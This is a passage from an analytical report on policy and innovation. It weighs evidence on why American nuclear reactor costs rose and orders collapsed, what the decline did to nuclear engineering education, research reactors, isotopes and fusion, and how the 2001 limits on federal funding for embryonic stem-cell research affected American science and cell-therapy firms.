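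Productivity data provide better evidence for the earlier period. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites as in American construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests the new rules after Three Mile Island were partly to blame. But surveys of craft workers found them unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were short of tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. Better management could have prevented much of this under the same rules.

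### Demand, interest and standard designs

Regulation explains the rise in costs better than it explains the collapse in orders. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, doubling each decade, but growth fell to less than half that rate after the oil shock of 1973. Utilities that had planned for another doubling no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. They also cancelled coal plants in these years, which nuclear safety rules cannot explain. Regulation still made the problem worse by lengthening construction, because a plant that takes twelve years to build is a riskier investment when demand is hard to predict.

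Critics of the regulatory explanation often point out that costs were rising before Three Mile Island. Breakthrough replies that the rules had already changed after Calvert Cliffs. It also accepts that labour and materials became more expensive in the 1970s, and that utilities had little reason to control spending when state regulators let them pass costs on to customers.

Pielke considers rule changes during construction the best-documented cause of the cost increase. He notes that the 2.8-fold jump after the accident excludes interest, so high interest rates cannot directly explain it. However, the comparison behind that figure probably exaggerates the accident's effect. Plants that were already running late were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so the later group would have looked slow and expensive even if the rules had stayed the same. Some utilities also slowed construction themselves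 when demand weakened.

Another explanation is that American companies built too many different plants to learn from repetition. Breakthrough argues that this is overstated, since Westinghouse and General Electric supplied most of the fleet and each kept developing one basic type of reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities built in the largest numbers, and that in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a reactor model was therefore not enough to reduce costs. However, the plants around those reactors still differed, and having the same builder repeat the whole plant might have worked better.

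### France, South Korea and China

Other countries' experience shows that reactor costs need not rise as they did in the United States. France started from an imported Westinghouse design, and most reactors in its first large series took 65 to 90 months to build. Costs there rose only modestly until it moved to more complex models. Pielke puts South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, at about $3,500 per kilowatt. Reactors begun there in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt, and larger ones begun between 2008 and 2013 cost slightly more. In China the cost per kilowatt fell from about $5,180 for an early plant built with French technology to about $1,300 for the most recent domestic design.

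The South Korean data come from the state-owned company that builds and runs the reactors, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified costs from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Construction times are easier to check, and all three countries have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990.

France is the most useful comparison because it was building similar reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. If reactor technology alone had driven up costs, France's would have risen almost as much as America's. The difference must come largely from conditions in the United States, but regulation was only one of them. A single state-owned utility ordered France's reactors, while dozens of American companies bought theirs from four competing manufacturers. China and South Korea also had central direction and rapidly growing demand.

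Pielke concludes that American costs rose because of policy choices, which for him include the failure to standardise and the fragmented industry as well as safety rules. The overruns at the Vogtle plant support this broader explanation. He cites a Department of Energy report that attributes them to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and workers who lacked experience after a 30-year break in construction. The second of the plant's two new reactors was cheaper to build than the first, which suggests that crews were relearning the job.

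Regulation was probably a major cause of the cost increases, particularly for plants that were partly built in 1979. It is less convincing as the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1974. No study reliably separates the effects of regulation from those of other causes, because delay, expensive borrowing and weak demand each made the others more damaging.

### What drove innovation in reactors

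The slowdown did not end invention in the field. In *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, Berthélemy (2012) studied 7,999 patent applications from twelve OECD countries between 1974 and 2008. He counted only the first application for each invention, so those also patented abroad were not counted twice. He also used a second measure that gave more weight to patents cited by later reactor patents within five years.

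He then tested whether patenting rose or fell with public research spending, reactor construction, cancelled projects and the activity of safety regulators. His method is related to difference-in-differences, so the estimates come from how individual countries departed from the common trend.

| Change of 10 per cent | Estimated change in patent applications |
|---|---|
| More public spending on reactor research | +0.7% |
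| More new reactor capacity at home | +0.6% |
| More new reactor capacity abroad | +1.2% |
| More accumulated patents from earlier years | +4.2% |
| More capacity cancelled during construction | −0.6% |

Reactor construction in other countries partly replaced the lost home market. About two-thirds of the inventions were patented in more than one country, so companies were interested in foreign sales. Even so, annual patent applications fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005, and public research spending also fell steeply. When Berthélemy weighted patents by citations, research spending and construction at home had larger effects, which suggests they encouraged more valuable inventions.

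The negative effect of cancellations is relevant to the United States because 41 of the 51 projects cancelled during construction were there. Berthélemy treats cancellations as a sign of political decisions after nuclear accidents. But utilities also cancelled plants because they needed less power, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of regulation.

His findings on safety regulation are mixed. Countries produced more patents when inspections were more frequent, perhaps because companies invented ways to comply. They produced fewer when regulators ordered more temporary closures, but this result disappears with a different statistical method. The estimated effect of inspections on citation-weighted patents is negative in his main results but positive in most of his checks. The study covers only invention in reactor technology, so it cannot show what happened to neighbouring fields.

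### Loosening the rules since 2024

Congress has begun to ease regulatory pressure on the industry. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to license nuclear energy efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting its use. The act also provides for prizes for new technology and lower licensing fees (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026).

President Trump went further in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on new reactors and within a year on applications to keep existing ones running. It also addresses the ratchet by telling the agency to set a high threshold for demanding design changes once construction is under way. A separate order allows the Departments of Energy and Defense to authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders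 to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. In March the agency completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for many types of reactor. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that by May the NRC had also issued a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming and approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. A new rule on contested licensing hearings applies from 3 December. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC expects the most complex cases to conclude within about 13 months under this rule.

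The most disputed change concerns radiation. The NRC has long required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", on the assumption that any exposure carries some risk. In his order, Trump called that assumption unscientific. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the agency was preparing in August to drop the standard. The NRC had already left the phrase out of Part 53. In *Navigating Nuclear*, Campbell (2026) described this omission as a possible sign of the agency's wider approach.

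Faster deadlines will also test the NRC's capacity. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes unusually high staff losses and quotes a commissioner who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Even if the NRC meets every deadline, licensing reform alone will not supply the reliable components and trained crews that Vogtle lacked.

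## What happened to the fields around nuclear power?

After American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, nuclear engineering departments lost most of their students and universities closed more than half of their research reactors. Later, hospitals ran short of a radioactive material for medical scans, and NASA ran short of another that powers space probes. The collapse of nuclear power contributed to some of these problems but had little to do with others. Regulation was only one reason for the collapse, so if a field declined along with nuclear power, safety rules were not necessarily the cause.

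### Research in nuclear physics

The most ambitious estimate of the damage to research comes from *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, a working paper by Poberejsky and Gex (2024) of Northwestern University. They argue that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They sorted patents from the European Patent Office's database by subject. In the category "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", patents worldwide fell from about 250 a year before the accident to around 30 in 1980, and stayed below 50 for two decades. No other category of nuclear patents fell so sharply, and patents on radiation protection nearly tripled.

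Poberejsky and Gex estimated what would have happened without the accident using a method called synthetic control. It combines several comparison groups, weighted so that the mixture closely follows the affected group before the event. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards counts as the effect. The comparison groups were the other categories of nuclear patents. By 2020 the estimated total without the accident was 495 patents, while the actual total was 156. The researchers value the missing patents at about $3 billion.

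They also found that the field had not run out of scientists. American universities awarded about 85 doctorates a year in nuclear physics and 104 in nuclear engineering throughout 1975–1999.

The main weakness is that the category with the missing patents has little to do with nuclear power plants. USPTO's *CPC definition G21H* (2025) defines the category as covering nuclear batteries, which turn radioactive decay directly into electricity, and various other uses of radiation. Fission and fusion reactors have their own categories. Poberejsky and Gex found no comparable break in patents on fission reactors, and the fall in reactor patents that Berthélemy recorded came after 1984.

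A collapse in nuclear battery patents could still be a spillover, but there are other explanations. Surgeons in the 1970s gave some patients plutonium-powered pacemakers, which long-lived lithium batteries soon made unnecessary. The fall also looks too sudden for the accident to have caused it. Patents usually take a couple of years to issue, so inventors would have applied for most of those issued in 1980 before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex's figures also conflict. They put American patents in this category at 60 a year in the late 1970s, but their table of running totals rises by only 41 over the whole decade.

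The comparison groups are also a problem, because the accident probably affected them. If it pushed inventors towards radiation protection, that would have raised the synthetic total and made the shortfall look larger.

Poberejsky and Gex calculate from these results that, without the accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors, new reactors would be three times as powerful, and the whole fleet could supply about 94 per cent of the country's electricity. The estimate of 200 reactors relies on countries that kept building. They leave out countries that stopped, such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, arguing that these would contaminate the comparison, but this means choosing cases by their outcome. The estimate of reactor power relies on a correlation with patents in the category that excludes reactors.

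The loss of research money is better documented. US public spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion in the late 1990s, in 2022 prices. Much of this cut fell on nuclear power itself rather than on neighbouring fields, and part of it had other causes. Spending on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, fell from about $2.5 billion to $0.1 billion by 1986. President Carter had opposed the main breeder project since 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, because he feared it would help spread plutonium for weapons.

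AI Impacts suggests that American regulation slowed nuclear research worldwide, and notes that countries building plants today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, is based on one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. This is some evidence for the claim, but an old type of reactor can contain a lot of new engineering, and falling demand for reactors would also have discouraged new designs.

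### Students and engineers

The clearest effect was on teaching. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) has surveyed American nuclear engineering programmes since 1972. The table combines figures from ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017) with later ORISE figures.

| Measure | High point | Low point | Later figure |
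|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled students, from third-year undergraduates up | Nearly 3,900 (1975) | 1,215 (2000) | Over 3,450 (2015) |
| Bachelor's degrees | Nearly 865 (1978) | 120 (2001) | 454 (2022) |
| Master's degrees | Over 550 (1977) | 130 (2002) | Over 300 a year (2012–2015) |
| Doctorates | Over 180 (1970) | About 65 (2002) | Highest since 1966 (2022) |

Enrolment in nuclear engineering peaked in 1975, just after reactor orders collapsed and four years before Three Mile Island. Bachelor's and master's degrees peaked two or three years later, as expected if existing students finished their courses while fewer new ones started. Bachelor's degrees then fell by 86 per cent. American engineering degrees overall kept rising until the mid-1980s and never fell nearly as far, so a general loss of interest in engineering cannot explain the decline.

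A report from the National Academies cited falling reactor orders, slower growth in electricity demand and an uncertain economic and regulatory climate as causes. It also noted that the government had cut its support for scholarships and research. These causes are hard to separate, but all except the cuts in government support worked by reducing the number of jobs students could expect in nuclear power.

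The recovery after 2000 also followed job prospects. Texas A&M had 55 students majoring in nuclear engineering in 1998 and 134 in 2001, and its department head credited high starting salaries. No new plant was under construction at the time, but existing plants needed staff, and people had begun to talk of a nuclear revival. Interest has since been uneven. ORISE (2024) reported that total degrees in 2021 and 2022 were the lowest in more than a decade, even though doctorates reached a record. But the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Undergraduate Student Enrollment* page reports the department's largest ever incoming class in 2025.

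Other fields gained some of the talent. By about 1990, power reactors accounted for less than 15 per cent of research funding in nuclear engineering departments, according to the National Academies, while research in other areas of nuclear engineering, including medicine, was growing. The nuclear scientist James Duderstadt told Congress in 2000 that students were leaving for software engineering and biotechnology, "where they see the real action". Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have become reactor engineers, but they probably helped the fields they joined.

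Losing students causes problems later. Markard, Bento and colleagues (2020) observe in *Destined for decline?* that the knowledge behind an abandoned technology usually survives, but that the technology is slow to revive once the training programmes, skilled workers and suppliers have gone. The inexperienced crews at Vogtle are an example.

### University research reactors

University reactors produce neutrons for research and teaching, not electricity. Physicists use the neutrons to study materials, while geologists, archaeologists and forensic scientists use them to identify traces of chemical elements. American universities had 63 of these reactors in 1979 and about 27 by 2002, according to Physics Today's *University Research Reactors Compete for DOE Handouts* (2002). In the *Annual Report for the Research Reactor Infrastructure Program*, Morrell (2021) counted 25.

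The decline of nuclear power is part of the explanation, because a university can more easily justify a reactor that trains large classes of future engineers. Federal support for nuclear education also fell steeply after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to the American Physical Society.

But many of the reactors had few users. Most ran for only 10 to 40 hours a week, and researchers could often get more intense neutron beams for free at national laboratories. Cornell University decided to close its reactor in 2002 despite protests from students and staff. Robert Richardson, the Nobel-winning physicist who recommended the closure, acknowledged that the reactor supported valuable research but said it had "far too little use". Many nuclear scientists told Physics Today that the country had probably not needed all 63 reactors.

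Visualizing Energy's *Where are the world’s nuclear research reactors?* counts 227 research reactors operating worldwide in 2023 and 520 that had closed permanently. So the American closures were not unusual, although the worldwide total includes many American reactors. A country can keep a research reactor without having any nuclear power plants, as Malaysia and Peru do.

The sciences that depend on neutrons probably suffered more from the closure of large government reactors than from that of small campus ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Research Reactors Dwindling in U.S. as Funding, Interest Drop*, John Bernard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said Europe was spending ten times as much as the United States on neutron scattering, a way of studying the structure of materials. That gap reflected research budgets as well as the state of nuclear power. Since 2006 American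 scientists have also been able to use a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that produces intense neutron beams without a reactor.

Universities have recently started planning reactors again. Abilene Christian University in Texas is planning what its *General questions about the project* calls the first American university research reactor approved in more than 30 years. The University of Illinois, which shut its old reactor in the late 1990s, applied for permission to build a new one in March 2026. The NRC accepted the application for review in May, according to its *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*. Pennsylvania State University has also begun working with the NRC on a new design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New coolants, new fuels*.

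### Medical isotopes

About four-fifths of nuclear medicine scans use technetium-99m, a radioactive tracer that hospitals obtain from decaying molybdenum-99. Suppliers cannot stockpile molybdenum-99 because half of it decays every 66 hours. In 2009 and 2010, long shutdowns at two ageing reactors that produced it, at Chalk River in Canada and Petten in the Netherlands, caused a worldwide shortage. Hospitals postponed some scans and replaced others with different methods.

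The decline of nuclear power does not explain this shortage. Both reactors made isotopes and neutrons for research and supplied no electricity to the grid. The United States depended on imports because its last commercial producer, a reactor in Tuxedo, New York, had closed in 1989 after a leak. Private companies had little reason to replace it. Foreign governments had paid for the reactors that made most of the world's supply, so the isotope sold for less than it would have cost to make in a new reactor.

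Canada had a large nuclear power industry and still ran short. It built two new reactors to replace the one at Chalk River, but abandoned them in 2008 because they did not behave as their designers had predicted.

Australia outlawed nuclear power plants in 1998 but kept research reactors legal. It opened a new one near Sydney in 2007 and became one of the main suppliers of molybdenum-99. The ban on nuclear power did not prevent this closely related industry from growing, because it could still use research reactors.

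Fear of anything nuclear may have made it harder to find a site for a new isotope reactor in the United States. But that fear would have been an obstacle even if utilities had kept building nuclear power plants.

### Plutonium for space probes

Probes that travel too far from the Sun for solar panels often run on plutonium-238, which gives off heat for decades as it decays. The two Voyager probes have used it since 1977. Bombs use a different isotope of plutonium, but the United States made plutonium-238 in the same government reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. Production ended in 1988, when those reactors shut down.

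The shortage therefore came from the closure of weapons reactors. The government grew more worried about their safety after Chernobyl, and the end of the Cold War removed most of the need for them. Commercial power plants had never been the source, because the plutonium isotopes in their spent fuel are very hard to separate.

NASA used up old stocks of plutonium-238 and bought more from Russia until deliveries stopped around 2010. Congress turned down several requests to fund new production, partly because NASA and the Department of Energy disagreed about how to share the cost. Oak Ridge made a first new batch of 50 grams in 2015, using a research reactor. More commercial plants would not have restarted production sooner. At most, a larger nuclear industry might have given the programme more political support.

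### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas existing nuclear plants split heavy ones. It could have benefited from the troubles of those plants, since it offered nuclear energy without the risk of a meltdown. Congress seemed ready to support fusion, and in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, it passed a law that aimed for a working demonstration plant by 2000.

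Congress did not provide the money to meet that goal. Poberejsky and Gex report that US spending on fusion research fell from $1.6 billion in 1979 to $0.4 billion in 1996. Spending on fission research fell even more, to about $30 million in the late 1990s. Fusion's share of the nuclear research budget therefore rose from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, but the money cut from fission did not go to fusion.

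These cuts probably had more to do with cheap oil than with the reputation of nuclear power. The US government spent heavily on alternatives to oil after the price shock of 1973, and lost interest when prices fell in the 1980s. Federal money for solar research also fell steeply in those years, although solar power did not share nuclear power's reputation for accidents. Europe and Japan, which went on building fission reactors, kept large fusion machines running after the leading American one closed in 1997. This fits the idea that fission and fusion decline together, but Europe and Japan also imported much of their fuel, so they had more reason to fund any alternative.

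Fusion has since grown without a revival of fission. Private investors have put billions of dollars into fusion companies. In 2022 a government laboratory in California produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. Most of the money for this work came from the nuclear weapons programme. The following year the NRC decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission plants, which exempts them from many of the rules that made reactors expensive.

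It is unclear how many fission engineers moved into fusion. The ORISE surveys record what new graduates plan to do but do not follow them through their careers.

### Flat energy use and the missing flying cars

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has also worked on nanotechnology, makes a much broader claim. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), he asks why so many of the machines that people in the 1950s and 1960s expected never arrived. His argument has five steps:

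1. For about three centuries, the useful energy available to industrial society grew by roughly 7 per cent a year. Population growth contributed about 3 percentage points, better efficiency 2, and higher energy use per person the other 2.
2. Energy use per person in the United States stopped growing in the 1970s.
3. The predictions that failed were mostly about machines that need a lot of energy, such as flying cars and passenger spacecraft. Predictions about computing and communications, which need much less, did better.
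4. Nuclear power could have supplied abundant cheap energy, but regulation and public hostility made it too expensive.
5. The failure of nuclear power therefore held back many other technologies.

Reactor cancellations do not explain well why energy use per person levelled off. That happened around 1973, while American nuclear output was still growing fast, and a reactor that a utility cancelled in 1974 would not have opened until the 1980s. Oil prices are a better explanation. They roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and rose sharply again at the end of the decade, and reactors could not easily replace oil in cars and aircraft.

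Hall's supporters could reply that expensive oil explains why growth stopped, but not why it failed to resume when oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. With enough inexpensive reactors, they might say, the country could have electrified more of its economy and made synthetic fuel for the rest. This is possible, but would have taken an enormous number of reactors. If energy use per person had kept growing at 2 per cent a year for fifty more years, it would have reached 2.7 times its earlier level. Even the fleet that Poberejsky and Gex imagine, with its doubtful giant reactors, would produce only about as much electricity as the country uses now.

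Another objection is that greater efficiency lets people have more of what energy provides without using more of it. American economic output per person has more than doubled since 1973 without any lasting rise in energy use per person. A new refrigerator, for example, needs about a quarter of the electricity of a mid-1970s model. However, efficiency was also improving before the 1970s, and energy use per person rose anyway, so something else must have changed too. Apart from oil prices, one likely cause is that most American households already had a car and central heating by then, and a second car or a warmer house adds less to demand than a first car or a new heating system.

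Progress in computing and biology narrows Hall's claim but doesn't refute it. The first commercial microprocessor appeared in 1971, and the cost of reading a human genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. AI Impacts thinks nuclear regulation probably slowed American economic growth, but stresses that other industries kept innovating. This is all consistent with Hall's view, because he expects fields that need little energy to do well. His argument then applies only to machines that use a lot of power, not to technology in general.

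Even for those machines, energy may not have been the main obstacle. High-speed passenger vehicles use a lot of energy, but they are also dangerous and noisy, so the law often restricts them directly. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of noise. American factories made nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Hall himself puts much of the blame on lawsuits against manufacturers. Cheap electricity would not have removed the noise or the lawsuits.

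France is a useful comparison because it built the reactors that the United States did not. Reactors supplied 72 per cent of its electricity in 2018, according to Markard and colleagues, but it has no more flying cars than other countries. Hall could answer that French power was never cheap enough, or that a flying-car industry needs the American market. Both replies are reasonable, but they make his theory harder to test.

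### Which fields depended on nuclear power?

The evidence of a link is strongest for fields that relied on nuclear power for jobs and students, and weakest for those that had separate reactors and customers. The table ranks the fields in that order. Hall's claim is unproven, but it ranks above the two isotope shortages because they have well-established causes outside the power industry.

| Field | What happened | Other explanations | Link to nuclear power |
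|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear engineering education | Bachelor's degrees fell 86% from 1978 to 2001 | Less government support | Strong |
| University research reactors | From 63 in 1979 to 25 in 2021 | Low use, cost, better neutron sources elsewhere | Moderate |
| Fusion | US research funding fell 75% from 1979 to 1996 | Cheap oil, cuts to other energy research | Weak |
| Nuclear batteries | Patents collapsed around 1980 | Lithium batteries, unreliable counts | Weak |
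| Energy-hungry machines | Many predicted machines never arrived | Oil prices, lawsuits, noise and safety rules | Speculative |
| Plutonium-238 | US production stopped in 1988 | Closure of weapons reactors | Very weak |
| Molybdenum-99 | Worldwide shortage in 2009–10 | Ageing research reactors, prices too low to replace them | Little or none |

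## What did limits on stem-cell funding do to American science?

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC), which can develop into any cell type. American research that built on these cells fell well behind for about three years and then largely recovered. There is weaker evidence that the policy also hurt companies developing treatments from other kinds of cell. The effects of these limits are easier to study than those of nuclear power's decline, which happened over many years and for several reasons. The stem-cell limits began on a known date, surprised most scientists and applied in only one country.

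### What the policy allowed

James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. This law, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, is still in force. President Clinton's lawyers then argued that if private money had paid for destroying the embryo, federal money could pay for studying the cells that came from it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, invited grant applications in August 2000 and planned to judge them the following March, but the Bush administration put the applications on hold.

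Bush accepted the lawyers' argument but added a cut-off date. Federal grants could support work on cell lines that already existed on 9 August 2001, but not on newer ones. (A cell line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, so many scientists can share it.) Companies, donors and states could still pay for any hESC research that state law allowed. President Obama removed the cut-off on 9 March 2009.

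More than sixty stem-cell lines qualified for federal funding at first, according to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, but only about twenty ever reached researchers. Most of the early lines had grown on mouse cells that contaminated them, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. Scientists with federal grants who also wanted to study newer lines had to set up a separate laboratory for them.

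The policy was still more generous than that of the 1990s, when federal grants paid for no hESC research. As Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells*, it opened the first clear route to federal money for this work. In 2005 the government spent about $24 million on hESC research, out of roughly $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. The policy was more restrictive than Clinton's plan, which had no cut-off date.

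### A sharp fall and a recovery

To measure how much research built on the first discoveries about human embryonic stem cells, Furman and colleagues counted the yearly citations to 16 papers that NIH had listed as central to the field in June 2001. They compared these with citations to 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. The 2001 policy did not apply to RNA interference. Both fields took off in 1998 and excited biologists, but they use different techniques and materials, so scientists could not easily move between them.

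The method adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. It compares citations before and after the policy, by American and foreign authors, and to hESC and RNA interference papers. Suppose that foreign citations to both sets of papers tripled over some period, while American citations to the RNA interference papers doubled. American citations to the hESC papers should then also have doubled. If they rose by only a fifth, they would be 40 per cent below the expected level.

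| Period | American research building on the core hESC papers, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

Furman and colleagues put the overall loss at 35 to 40 per cent. The gap was widest in 2003, when American output was about 40 per cent of the expected level. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. They found a similar fall and rebound when they changed the comparison group from RNA interference papers to papers on any subject that had appeared alongside the core papers in the same journals.

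The drop in 2001 is puzzling because Bush did not announce his policy until August. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the presidential election, assuming that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. That is fast for biology, and many papers published in early 2001 must have been under way before the election, so something else may explain part of that year's fall. The larger losses of 2002 and 2003 fit the policy's timing better, although they could also reflect continued doubts about what the government would do next.

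At the 25 leading American universities, output averaged 33 per cent below expectation but returned almost to normal after 2003. At other American institutions, it averaged 46 per cent below and did not fully recover in the years studied. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and some of its scientists ran separate laboratories for their work on human embryonic stem cells. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but did not fall further, while papers with only American authors fell the most.

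### Why another study found no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research. They found 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010 in Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They compared where the researchers on those papers worked with where researchers on other stem-cell research and RNA interference worked.

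| Location of authors | hESC | Other stem-cell research, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules on hESC | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with tight rules on hESC | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The paper compares the American share of hESC papers with the American share of other stem-cell research, which was 31 per cent for the period since 1980. Counting only the years when hESC research existed, the American share of other stem-cell research was 29 per cent. By either figure, the United States did at least as well in hESC research as in the neighbouring fields.

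Timing explains much of the disagreement. Scientists published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 per cent of the total to 2010. If Americans would normally have written a third of them, or 14, a fall of 59 per cent would have meant about eight fewer papers, too few to noticeably change a share calculated from 1,847. The count also runs for almost two years after Obama lifted the cut-off, while the citation study ends in 2007.

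The two studies also measured different things. The 16 core papers averaged 32 citations each per year, or about 500 a year in total, which is far more than the early number of hESC papers. Many of the citing papers must therefore have been reviews or research on other subjects that drew on hESC findings. This suggests that some of the loss Furman and colleagues found was in neighbouring research, though they do not separate it out.

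How each study credits joint papers matters less. Vakili and colleagues credit the United States with any paper that has an American author, even if foreign partners did the restricted part of the work. Furman and colleagues mainly credited papers by the location of one lead author, but got similar results when they counted every paper with an American address.

It is harder to know what share of hESC research the United States would have had without the policy. Vakili and colleagues assume that Americans would have been about as prominent in hESC as in the other two fields. But an American laboratory had isolated the cells first, so the United States might have kept a larger share than usual. The citation study deals with this problem better because it uses data from before 2001. Its estimates for 2001 to 2003 are good evidence of an early setback, and the later count is good evidence that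 the United States did not stay behind for long. The studies' findings differ more for the middle years, when Furman and colleagues still find a loss of 29 per cent.

The policy also reduced the creation of new cell lines more than other hESC research. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists performed about 6 per cent worse in this work than in hESC research overall. Countries with flexible rules created more new lines, especially between 2002 and 2005. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment already prevented federal grants from paying for new lines, but the cut-off made new lines less useful because federally funded projects could not study them. Fewer than 10 per cent of hESC papers were about creating new lines, so even a large fall in that work would have had little effect on the total number of hESC papers.

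### Countries that restricted the research itself

The ten countries with tight rules provide a clearer test than the American policy, because most of them made at least some hESC research illegal rather than only limiting its funding. They produced 11 per cent of hESC papers and 28 per cent of other stem-cell papers, so their share of hESC papers was about 60 per cent smaller than their other stem-cell work would suggest.

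Stricter rules seem to have held back hESC research more. According to Furman and colleagues, Italy did not permit research even on existing lines, while Germany permitted it but did not let scientists make new lines. Italy's share of hESC papers was a quarter of its share of other stem-cell papers (1 per cent compared with 4 per cent), while Germany's was half (4 per cent compared with 8 per cent). These rounded percentages are too coarse to measure the effect of each rule.

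Research on other stem cells did not visibly suffer in these countries. The percentages Vakili and colleagues report for the periods from 1980 and from 1999 imply that the ten countries' share of this research was no higher before 1999 than afterwards. It was also slightly above their 25 per cent share of research on RNA interference, a field too distant for the rules to affect directly. If the restrictions had badly damaged research on other stem cells, the countries' share of it should have fallen behind. But the field may have gained scientists who could not work on embryonic cells, which could have hidden some harm.

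By the same calculation, the American share of other stem-cell research fell from about 40 per cent before 1999 to 29 per cent afterwards. China's rise is a more likely explanation than the funding policy. China's share grew from almost nothing to 11 per cent, and Chinese scientists did even better in RNA interference.

The ten-country comparison has some problems. Vakili and colleagues gave each country one label for the whole period, although several changed their rules, and they considered cultural attitudes as well as law. They put Japan among the countries with tight rules, while Furman and colleagues list it among the permissive ones. Leaving Japan out makes little difference, since the other nine countries still produced 7 per cent of hESC papers and 19 per cent of other stem-cell papers. It is harder to account for the possibility that fewer scientists in these countries wanted to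 use embryos in the first place. Public opposition could have produced both the laws and some of the shortfall.

### Companies developing other cell treatments

The broadest claim of harm concerns industry. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, studied cell therapy, which treats patients with living cells. Few of these treatments came from embryos. In 43 per cent of the projects they analysed, doctors would use the patient's own cells, which cannot be embryonic. If cell therapy as a whole suffered, the harm spread well beyond the research that Bush restricted.

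Huang and Jong's introduction describes a worldwide collection of 868 deals between universities and companies and 633 projects to develop cell therapies. Their analysis uses 864 deals and 521 projects, and their statistical tests cover 483 of those projects. They counted a project as a failure if the company that began it stopped work and no other company took it over.

| Years when projects began | American projects | Failure rate | Foreign projects | Failure rate |
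|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 41 | 76% | 19 | 79% |
| 2001–2003 | 52 | 92% | 27 | 85% |
| 2004–2008 | 106 | 67% | 107 | 75% |
| 2009–2011 | 52 | 27% | 79 | 24% |

Recent projects had not had much time to fail, which is the main reason the last row looks encouraging. Between the first two rows, American failure rates rose by 17 percentage points and foreign ones by 7, so about 10 points of the American increase had no foreign counterpart. Applied to 52 projects, that is about five extra failures. After allowing for differences between firms and projects, Huang and Jong put the predicted failure rate for 2001–2003 at 94 per cent for American projects and 82 per cent for foreign ones. They found no lasting effect on projects that began later.

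Huang and Jong suggest that the policy made investors and partners less confident in the whole field. A company testing a treatment made from adult cells still needs manufacturers, trained staff and investors, which are easier to find when the government supports related research. The policy could plausibly have affected adult-cell projects in this way, but the evidence is thin. The difference between American and foreign projects was not statistically significant when Huang and Jong controlled only for the size and age of the firm. It became strong when they also controlled for other features of the projects, including duration. Since failed projects stop early, duration is partly a result of failure, and controlling for it can distort the estimate.

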